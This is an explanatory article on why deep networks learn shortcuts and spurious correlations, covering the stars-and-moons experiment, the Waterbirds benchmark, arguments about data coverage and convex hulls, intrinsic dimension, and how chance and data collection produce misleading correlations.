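# Why deep networks trained on large, sparsely sampled data fail to generalise

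## How a network can pass its test with the wrong rule

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Such networks sort photographs, read medical scans and process text. They work with unstructured data, meaning raw images, sound or words without named variables to identify which parts matter. A network can score well on examples it has never seen and still fail when conditions change, often because it has learned a correlation that held only in the data it was given. For instance, if most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, it may learn to recognise the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects failures of this kind from across the field and proposes a common vocabulary for them.

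The problem has several other names, including spurious correlation, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that separate research communities developed under these names.

### How training sets a network's parameters

A network turns an input into an answer through layers of arithmetic. A black-and-white image enters as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by its own weight for that pixel and adds up the results. It passes the sum on if it is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer gives one score for each possible label. The weights are the network's parameters (each unit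 usually has one further constant), and changing them changes the rule by which the network sorts pictures.

A deep network can have far more weights than training images. In a small demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, described below, the network took images of 200 × 200 pixels and had a first layer of 1,024 units. That layer alone had 40,000 × 1,024 weights, or about 41 million, while the training set held 4,000 images.

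The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. The ordinary procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classification tasks the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer has a much higher loss than a hesitant one. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network in the demonstration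 went through its 4,000 images five times in batches of 100, making 200 adjustments.

The formula does not depend on how the network reaches its answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives labelled images but no definition of a waterbird. All settings of the weights that produce the right labels score equally well. When there are far more weights than examples, very many settings do so, and large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

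### What the two kinds of test measure

A perfect score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the right rule. For a better check, developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is an in-distribution test, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. It gives a good estimate of how often the network will be right on new examples from that source.

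An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a source that differs systematically from the training data, such as a new hospital, an unfamiliar background, or drawings in place of photographs. Not every difference makes an informative test. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good OOD test should have a clear shift in the data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Testing a network trained on photographs on white noise would meet the first condition but fail the second, because noise has no correct label.

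### Four nested sets of rules

Every setting of the weights implements a decision rule, which assigns labels to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each contained in the one before it. They illustrate the sets with the task of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

- All possible rules, most of which are useless. One would answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Both shapes are white, so this rule fails even on the training images.
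- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these go no further: a rule that amounts to a list of the training images with their labels would be right on all of them and would fail on new ones. This is overfitting, and an in-distribution test catches it.
- Rules that fit the training data and also pass an in-distribution test. In the star-and-moon task at least three rules qualify. One goes by shape, another by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and another by where in the picture the object sits.
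- The intended rule, which rests on the intended features, the properties that the designers want the decision to depend on. Here that is shape. This rule keeps working when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails on out-of-distribution data. In the example, counting pixels and going by location are both shortcuts. Overfitting is a different fault, and its usual remedy, checking on held-out data, does not protect against shortcuts.

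### The stars-and-moons experiment

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on the task. They made 2,000 images with a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and 2,000 with a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network with three layers reached 100% accuracy on these images and easily handled new ones with the same layout. They then tested it on 1,000 star images and 1,000 moon images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to classify the images by the shape's location.

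A network of this type can easily hold such a rule because each unit has a separate weight for each pixel. A single unit could separate the training images with positive weights on the pixels of the top right and bottom left quarters and negative weights on the rest. Its sum would be above zero for every star in the training set and below zero for every moon. To classify by shape, the network would have to recognise the same outline at every position, using different weights each time.

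No in-distribution test could have shown the fault. Every image from the original source has its star in one of the two star quarters, so the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on it and would get the same score on a test of any size. For the same reason, the training data could not show which of the two rules the network's designers wanted.

The experimenters also trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters (here 5 × 5 pixels) across the whole picture, on the same images. This network then averaged each filter's response over all positions, which discards most of the information about where an object was. It scored 100% both in training and on the rearranged images, so the data alone did not determine which rule a network would learn. The result is weaker evidence that the network learned shape than it appears, because an OOD test exposes a shortcut only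 if the change it makes causes that shortcut to fail. This test moved the objects without changing their sizes, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%.

### Waterbirds

In the stars and moons example, the misleading correlation has no exceptions. Real data usually contain a few, and the standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenery from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The backgrounds show oceans and lakes for water, and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear against the matching background.

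The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way to find such groups automatically, lists their sizes. The last column below gives the calculated score of a hypothetical rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
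| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |

The background agrees with the label in the first two groups, called the majority groups, but not in the other two, the minority groups. The background-only rule is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and would do about as well on any held-out sample with the same mix of groups. The rule therefore looks good by average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, is zero.

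Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type in the test set equally between land and water, because a test set with the training mix would contain too few minority images for a reliable measurement. They weighted each of the four groups by its share of the training set when calculating average accuracy, so the average still estimates an in-distribution score. They then trained a standard 50-layer image network with ERM. It labelled every training image correctly, but on test images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The failure barely affects the average because the minority groups are so small. A network that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

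A score of 60% is well above zero, so this network was using the bird as well as the background. How much it used each depended on how it was trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to that of the background-only rule, while average accuracy was still 93.8%. *ExMap* reports 76.8% worst-group accuracy for ERM with other settings. It also reports that the network's accuracy dropped from 98.1% to 44.2% when the scenery was removed from the images. This drop is consistent with heavy use of the background, though part of it may come from how odd a bird looks with nothing behind it.

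Three species labelled as waterbirds are actually landbirds, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats its measurements on a corrected version. Small differences between methods on the original labels therefore deserve little weight, but a gap of 37 points between the average and the worst group is too large to dismiss because of this error.

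The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears without pasted pictures. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. They also found the gap in a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" were associated with contradiction. The model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

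### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not under the changed conditions of interest. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task and on the conditions in which the network will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this by reversing the Waterbirds task. If the aim were to classify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. Similarly, a network that will only be used on birds in their usual surroundings loses little by relying on the background, and may gain from it when the bird is small or blurred.

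Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation in which neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 research papers and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The most common concern, in 44% of the papers, was whether a correlation generalises to new data. In 36%, it was whether the correlation was relevant to the task. Other papers used the term for correlations that do harm or that a person would not use. A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang's example is the tide, whose range varies with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon governs both. A model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well. They also observe that researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify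 the conditions it should cover, and no rule can generalise to all conditions.

A narrower dispute is whether a correlation without exceptions counts as spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label in the training set, as water does in Waterbirds. By that definition, the location of the stars and moons would not be spurious, since each quarter of the canvas goes with a single label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right here, because a correlation without exceptions is the hardest kind to detect from the data.

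A wrong rule is even harder to detect when people do not notice the feature it uses. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that toured Germany in the early 1900s and tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Cues that people overlook or cannot perceive are hidden cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an image classifier of an older, non-neural type that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy by relying mainly on a source tag printed on the photographs. Neural networks have similarly used hospital markings on X-rays to predict pneumonia.

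### Four views of the cause

Researchers broadly agree that networks learn shortcuts, but they disagree about the cause. One view is that the training data cover too little of the input space (the set of all inputs the network could be given) to rule out the shortcut. A second is that training favours whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, even when the data contain enough exceptions to show that it is unreliable. A third is that the objective is at fault, because minimising average error over pooled examples cannot separate a correlation that is stable across environments (the different settings in which people collect data, such as individual hospitals) from one that is not. A fourth is that the range of data is too narrow, and that ordinary training on broad enough data will remove the failure.

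## First view: the data cover too little of the input space

A training set specifies the right answer only for the inputs it contains. If a rule labels every training image correctly, another rule that differs from it only on one image outside the set fits the data equally well. On the first view, networks learn shortcuts mainly because the training set leaves out nearly all possible inputs. A picture of 200 × 200 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^40,000 forms, a number with more than 12,000 digits, while the stars-and-moons experiment used 4,000 pictures for training.

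The raw count overstates the problem, since almost all of those pictures would look like static and would not need labels. Researchers have measured coverage in several other ways, and their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### How many examples fill a space

Suppose the right answer depends on d quantities, each between 0 and 1, and changes slowly enough that one example determines the answer for every input within a distance ε. To determine every answer, a training set then needs an example within ε of every possible input. The minimum number of examples is the covering number of the input space, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover it. This number grows roughly as (1/ε)^d. With ε = 0.1, one quantity requires about 10 examples, two require about 100, and thirty require about 10^30.

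Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, apply this count to conditions that vary continuously, such as the angle of an object or the delay of a signal. They argue that a guarantee at a given resolution requires an example in every cell of that size, unless we assume something about how the rule behaves between examples. A network may well give the right answer in an empty cell, but nobody could establish that from the training data alone.

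### Counting combinations

Coverage can also be measured by counting combinations of the factors people usually use to describe pictures, such as the animal, background, pose and lighting. Ten factors with ten possible values each would give 10^10 combinations. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image networks, has about 1.28 million training images. Even if every image showed a different combination, they would cover only 0.013% of the total.

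Patel and Soltanalian prove what such gaps cost in the worst case. They divide the inputs into M cells and allow each cell to have either of two labels, regardless of the labels of the others. A learner with no example from a cell can only guess its label, and will be wrong half the time. If the cells are equally likely, the chance that N random examples all miss a particular cell is (1 − 1/M)^N. In the worst case, therefore, the expected error is at least

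½ × (1 − 1/M)^N

With M = 10^10 and N = 1.28 million, the bound is 49.99%, practically the same as guessing. Lowering it to 5% would take about 23 billion examples.

The result assumes that the label of one cell carries no information about the label of any other, which is true of few practical tasks. If the label depends only on the animal, a learner restricted to rules about the animal needs one example of each of the ten animals. Rules that depend on two factors at a time need more examples, but still not many. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are only 4,500 pairs of values, and every image contains 45 of them. If the factors varied independently, about 1,000 images would probably include all 4,500, and 1.28 million images would include each one about 12,800 times. A data set that covers almost none of the full combinations can therefore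 still include every pair of values many times.

Factors in real photographs do not vary independently, however. Cows stand on grass far more often than on sand, and even a very large collection can lack a particular pairing. The stars-and-moons data had eight possible combinations of two shapes and four quarters of the canvas. Four never occurred, which was enough to reduce accuracy to chance. A few images from the missing combinations would have prevented the location rule from fitting the data exactly. The effect of a gap therefore depends on which combinations are missing, and the overall percentage covered is a poor guide to that.

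Waterbirds fits the coverage view less well. Its training set contains all four combinations of bird and background, yet the network trained by Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 60%. A defender of the view can fairly reply that 56 photographs of waterbirds on land are very few for all the species, poses and landscapes within that group. But this reply makes the view hard to refute, because every data set has gaps at some level of detail. Experiments that deliberately vary coverage, which bear mainly on the fourth view, give a better test.

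### A test on unseen cells

Patel and Soltanalian also ran an experiment in which they deliberately left certain cells empty. Each input was a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them, and the task was to decide whether a path of links connected a start node to a target node. They trained networks on 16,384 graphs with 8 nodes each and tested them on graphs with up to 24 nodes. A path existed in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%.

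| Method | Accuracy with 8 nodes | Accuracy with 24 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 97.79% | 73.05% |
| Graph neural network, four layers | 99.97% | 95.48% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |

The standard algorithm for the task is breadth-first search, which follows links outward from the start node until it reaches the target or runs out of nodes. A graph neural network applies one learned operation to every node and its neighbours.

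The design of the inputs explains much of the difference. The fully connected network received every graph in a format with room for 24 nodes, with zeros in the unused places. A weight on an input that is always zero has no effect on the loss, so the training examples gave no information about how to set many of the weights that the larger graphs used. The graph neural network had no separate weights for the extra nodes, and what it learned on eight nodes carried over to the rest. The convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment had a similar advantage, because it used the same filters at every position.

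The experimenters used the same range of link probabilities for graphs of all sizes, so nodes in the larger graphs also had more links on average. The fall of almost 25 points therefore cannot be attributed to size alone.

Built-in structure does not determine the right answer for every input either. Patel and Soltanalian prove that two rules can both satisfy a known symmetry, match on all the training data and still differ elsewhere. A network designed to give the same answer wherever an object appears can extend what it learns from one picture of a star to every position, but this does not help it with a shape that never appears in the training set.

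### Whether new images lie between the old ones

One common explanation for why networks succeed is that they interpolate, filling in answers between their training examples. A geometric version of this idea uses the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. On this definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull of the training data and extrapolates when it lies outside.

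Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions new inputs almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi. They state that as the number of dimensions d grows, a new point becomes almost certain to fall inside the hull of N earlier points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is smaller.

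That statement greatly underestimates the number of points needed. At around 2^(d/2) points, at least one point in the sample begins to fall inside the hull of the others. A typical new point falls inside only when the sample is much larger. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that when N is close to (d/2x)^(d/2), the chance that a new point falls inside approaches e^(−x) as d grows. The chance is even when x = 0.69. The last column below applies this limiting formula to finite values of d, so its figures are very rough.

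| Dimensions d | 2^(d/2)/d | Points needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1,100 | about 10^20 |
| 60 | about 18 million | about 10^49 |
| 100 | about 10^13 | about 10^93 |

The numbers are so large because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) makes this point to explain why new data require extrapolation even when they come from the same source. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 19% of the area of a disc, 96% of the volume of a ball in 30 dimensions, and more than 99.99% in 100 dimensions. A new point is therefore nearly always close to the edge, outside the hull of the sample.

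Images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real data from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. As they took larger patches from the centre of each picture, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially with the number of pixel values, and it was negligible long before the patches covered the full picture. They then converted each image into 512 features, either by taking random weighted sums of its pixels or by passing it through a network trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the features at random.

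| Test images inside the training hull | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random sums | 50,000 | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, trained network | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random sums | 50,000 | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random sums | 1 million | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

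If 1,100 examples were enough in 30 dimensions, nearly every test image in the last column would be inside. The measured shares are still higher than the formula for an evenly filled ball predicts, probably because feature values cluster around the middle of their range.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the training hull. The CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull when images were represented by the 64 features that a trained network computed just before its final decision. However, the test images were fairly close to the hull. The furthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from it, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838 units. Random points would be much further from the hull.

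### Why the convex hull is a poor guide to failure

These measurements create a difficulty for the coverage view, although they are often cited in support of it. The test images outside the hull are ordinary in-distribution images, and networks classify them well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether samples lie inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise. If a network extrapolates both when it succeeds on data from a familiar source and when it fails on data from a new one, extrapolation in this sense cannot explain the difference.

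The hull measure can count a new point as outside the data even when it is very close to an existing point. If a thousand points are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are about a third of a degree apart. Any other point on the circle is very close to one of them but lies outside their hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested a similar case with points along a single curve that wound through many dimensions. One number could describe a position on the curve, but the number of samples needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through.

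Yousefzadeh draws a more useful distinction between inputs that are moderately outside the hull but within the scope of the training data, and inputs that are outside that scope altogether. For example, a handwritten digit is outside the scope of CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and a network trained on that data may confidently label the digit as a cat. Pixel distance does not mark the boundary of the scope, because changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat across the picture, can shift the image a long way in pixel space without changing the correct label. Yousefzadeh does not specify where the scope of a data set ends, which a developer would need to know.

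### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training the same network many times gives more direct evidence that the data leave the rule undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently in use.

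In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks of the same 50-layer design on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Their scores varied more on stress tests, which changed the images in specific ways, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to decide which of the 50 to use.

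The pattern also appeared in medical imaging. Networks that assessed retinal photographs performed equally well on familiar cameras. Their performance differed on a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks that identified skin conditions differed in their accuracy on particular skin types. In BERT, a language model, the seed also affected how much the model relied on certain correlations.

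*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes these cases from structural failures, in which relying on the wrong feature improves the score on held-out data. In a structural failure, all the networks would probably go wrong in much the same way. This limits what the experiment can show about shortcuts. Variation between seeds is strong evidence that the data did not determine the rule. It can explain why one network does worse than another under changed conditions, but not a drop that all 50 share.

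### The objection from low intrinsic dimension

The calculations for high-dimensional spaces assume that data spread out in all available directions, but many researchers think that images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe its variation. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that natural data lie on or near a smooth surface of low dimension.

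Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated this dimension in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) by comparing the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface, so the rate of growth gives the dimension. Depending on how many neighbours the calculation included, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each at the usual size. As a check, Pope and colleagues applied the method to dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

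Pope and colleagues then tested which of the two dimensions matters for learning by training networks to tell generated pictures of basenjis from generated pictures of beagles. The networks needed more examples to reach the same error when the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 128 and the picture size stayed fixed. The number of examples needed hardly changed when the pictures grew from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels and the number of free inputs stayed fixed. The pattern on real images was similar but less regular, and they accept that other properties of the data matter too.

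This is a good reason to disregard any argument based on the number of pixels, but it does not make coverage complete. In theory, the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Even splitting each dimension only in half gives 67 million cells for 26 dimensions and about 9 trillion for 43, far more than the 1.28 million images in ImageNet. For MNIST, the same division gives between 128 and 8,192 cells, which its tens of thousands of training images could fill several times over. By this rough measure, coverage is thin for photographs and fairly good for handwritten digits.

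The objection is also limited because the estimate describes variation only among the collected images, and images from another source may vary in other directions. The stars-and-moons training images varied almost only in the shape's position, which two numbers describe. The 2,000 images of each shape densely covered that shape's quarters of the canvas, but the network still failed in the other quarters. Low intrinsic dimension helps explain why networks do well on in-distribution tests, but it does little to help them generalise to images from a different source.

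### How networks succeed with sparse data

Assumptions about the rule can also make up for missing examples. Patel and Soltanalian give a case in which one can calculate the benefit exactly. A learner that considers only linear formulas has to recover a hidden signal from m noisy measurements, and the best possible method is also linear. After N examples, the learner's expected error exceeds the unavoidable error by a fraction m/(N − m − 1). With 32 measurements, 353 examples bring the excess down to 10%, whereas covering a 32-dimensional space in steps of one tenth would take about 10^32 examples. Patel and Soltanalian emphasise that some excess remains for any finite N, so a method with the correct formula built in always does better on average. The speed of the improvement is just as important for the coverage view, because it shows that a learner restricted to the right kind of rule can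 do well with a tiny share of the possible inputs.

Deep networks have no such explicit restriction, yet they too can succeed when coverage is poor. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study what they call sparse cases, which the manifold hypothesis does not cover because there is either too little data to sample the surface densely or no continuous surface to sample. Their example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. No smooth path leads from one sum to the next, but networks can learn the task from some of the sums and answer the rest correctly.

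Walker and colleagues attribute success in these cases to a property they call normal alignment. Near each training example x, a small change to the input affects a normally aligned network's output only through its component along the direction of x. The network then behaves like a set of templates, each matched to one example. Walker and colleagues prove that, when data are sparse and the steepness of the output is limited, such networks achieve the lowest possible training loss. They also prove that these networks are the most robust to small disturbances of the training inputs. In an experiment on modular addition, a related but weaker form of alignment rose along with accuracy on held-out sums.

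By their definition, sparsity depends on both the data and the model. Adding altered copies of the images to an MNIST training set reduced alignment, while enlarging a network trained on a fixed number of CIFAR-10 images raised it. The same dataset can therefore be sparser for one network than for another, so a count of examples probably cannot measure coverage by itself. The robustness theorems cover small disturbances around training examples, not a change of hospital or background, so they do not show whether a network that performs well despite sparse data has learned a shortcut.

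### Permission without selection

If training picked at random from all the rules that fit the data, a network would score about 50% on new images in a task with two labels, even on images from the same source, because nearly all of these rules give arbitrary answers outside the training set. Real networks do far better, so something in their design and training must strongly favour certain rules over others that fit equally well. The stars-and-moons experiment also supports this conclusion, since different networks were trained on identical images with identical gaps, and only the fully connected one learned the location rule.

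Coverage still matters, because filling a gap in the data leaves fewer rules that fit. Once the training data include stars in all four quarters, a network that goes by location alone will make errors in training. But thin coverage cannot explain why a network so often learns a rule that relies on the background or the location when many other rules also fit. One possible explanation is that training favours the features that are easiest to learn.

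## Where misleading correlations in large datasets come from

A network can learn a shortcut only if a misleading feature correlates with the label in its training data. Some of these correlations arise because a large dataset has so many features that a few will match the labels by chance. Others come from how people gathered the data, for example from which hospitals supplied the X-rays. Adding more data of the same kind weakens the chance correlations but not those produced by the collection process.

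### The largest correlation that chance produces

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a feature and a label are each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation in a sample of n examples is roughly the average of feature times label over those examples. If the two are unrelated, each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average has mean 0 and variance 1/n. A chance correlation is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples.

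With many features, a few will go well beyond the typical size. The average is close to normally distributed, so the probability that one feature's correlation exceeds t in either direction is at most about e^(−nt²/2). Among p unrelated features, the expected number that exceed t is at most about p × e^(−nt²/2). This falls to one when t equals

√(2 ln p / n)

which is roughly the largest correlation that chance will produce. For a million features, 2 ln p is 27.6. The largest correlation is then about 0.17 with 1,000 examples and about 0.005 with a million. The number of features matters much less than the number of examples, since a billion features would raise the first figure only to 0.20.

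The approximation breaks down when there are very few examples. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the largest correlation for normally distributed data, and notes that this correlation can approach 1 if the number of features keeps growing while the number of examples stays fixed. With ten examples and a million features, the largest correlation is about 0.98 under that distribution. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) lists spurious correlation among the main statistical problems of large, high-dimensional data.

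Features that are each weakly correlated with the label can also combine to give a stronger correlation. Ten features that each have a correlation of 0.15 with the label, and are uncorrelated with one another, have a combined correlation of √(10 × 0.15²), or about 0.47. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) works out how large the best such combination is likely to be when the features have no real connection with the outcome.

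These chance correlations tend not to recur in new data. If a developer picks the feature with the strongest chance correlation out of a million in one sample of 1,000, its expected correlation in another sample is zero. A rule that relies on that feature will do worse on held-out data, so the rule is overfitted and is not a shortcut. Chance correlations therefore cannot explain why a network passes its in-distribution test and then fails elsewhere.

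This reassurance holds only if the n observations are independent. A million X-rays from three hospitals provide only three independent values of anything that is the same throughout a hospital, such as the make of its scanner. With three values, a perfect match between scanner and disease rate could easily be luck. A random split would put images from all three hospitals in both the training and test sets, so the match would appear in the test set too.

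### The argument from Ramsey theory

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that larger databases make the problem of misleading correlations worse. They were responding to Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine, who proposed in 2008 that correlations in enough data could replace scientific theories.

The argument uses Ramsey theory, the study of how large a structure must be to guarantee that it contains some regular pattern. The standard example is a party of six people, which always includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If the guest knows three and any two of them know each other, those two and the guest are mutual acquaintances. If no two of them know each other, the three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works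 with the relations reversed. Ramsey's theorem extends the result to groups of any size and to any number of relations, provided the whole set is large enough.

Van der Waerden proved a related theorem about strings of symbols. The string 01100110 has no three equally spaced positions with the same digit, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a triple. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain one. Longer runs of equally spaced matches, whatever their length, also become unavoidable once the string is long enough.

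Calude and Longo treat such patterns as correlations in a database, and call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. Because the theorems apply to every large enough set, the patterns appear even in data generated by coin tosses. Nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can describe them much more briefly. For instance, fewer than one in 10^82 binary strings of 2,048 digits can be shortened by 13.6%. Calude and Longo therefore conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

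The theorems are correct, but the patterns they guarantee are very small. If coin tosses decided which of a million people knew one another, the expected number of groups of 40 who were all acquaintances or all strangers would be far below one. The theorems therefore cannot guarantee even a group of 40, or 0.004% of the people. To affect a network's average accuracy, a correlation normally has to hold across a much larger share of the examples. As a database grows, the number of patterns increases, as Calude and Longo maintain, but the strongest chance correlation between a fixed set of features and a label gets weaker.

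These patterns also fail on held-out data. If a random string has zeros at ten equally spaced positions, the next position in the series is still as likely to hold a one as a zero. The claim that most correlations are spurious depends on treating every possible string as equally likely. Ordinary software can compress photographs and text considerably, so real databases are not typical strings. The argument is a good reason not to trust a pattern merely because someone found it in a large database, but it does little to explain shortcuts.

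### Cues carried by a few examples

Held-out data can expose a chance correlation only if the feature involved appears often enough to affect the score. A feature that appears in a few training images may not appear in the test images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the example of a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher probability of showing Blair to other pictures with pink backgrounds.

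To measure the effect, they added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. They used three collections of 50,000 to 60,000 training images each: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and measured the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, this share increased significantly after only three altered training images, for both of the classes tried in each collection. Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, whether the training set had no altered images or 1,000.

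The overall correlation in these experiments was tiny. If a pattern appears on 3 of 60,000 images, all from a class that makes up a tenth of the data, its correlation with that class is about 0.02. Among a million unrelated features, the strongest chance correlation would be about as large. But every training image with the pattern had the same label, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule that the pattern predicts the class. Rare cues of this strength could therefore arise by accident in any large collection, and a standard test would miss them.

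Planted noise may be easier to learn than anything in an ordinary photograph, so Yang and colleagues also tested natural settings such as autumn scenery. They removed every training image with a given setting and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the inputs both reduced the effect of the planted patterns, but neither removed it.

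### How selection creates a lasting correlation

A correlation that affects many examples and also holds in held-out test data usually has another origin. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use a simple model to show how the people who collect data can produce one. They consider language tasks with two labels, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and assume that in an ideal dataset no single word would help predict the label, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Half of the reviews containing "amazing" would then be negative, with phrases such as "not amazing".

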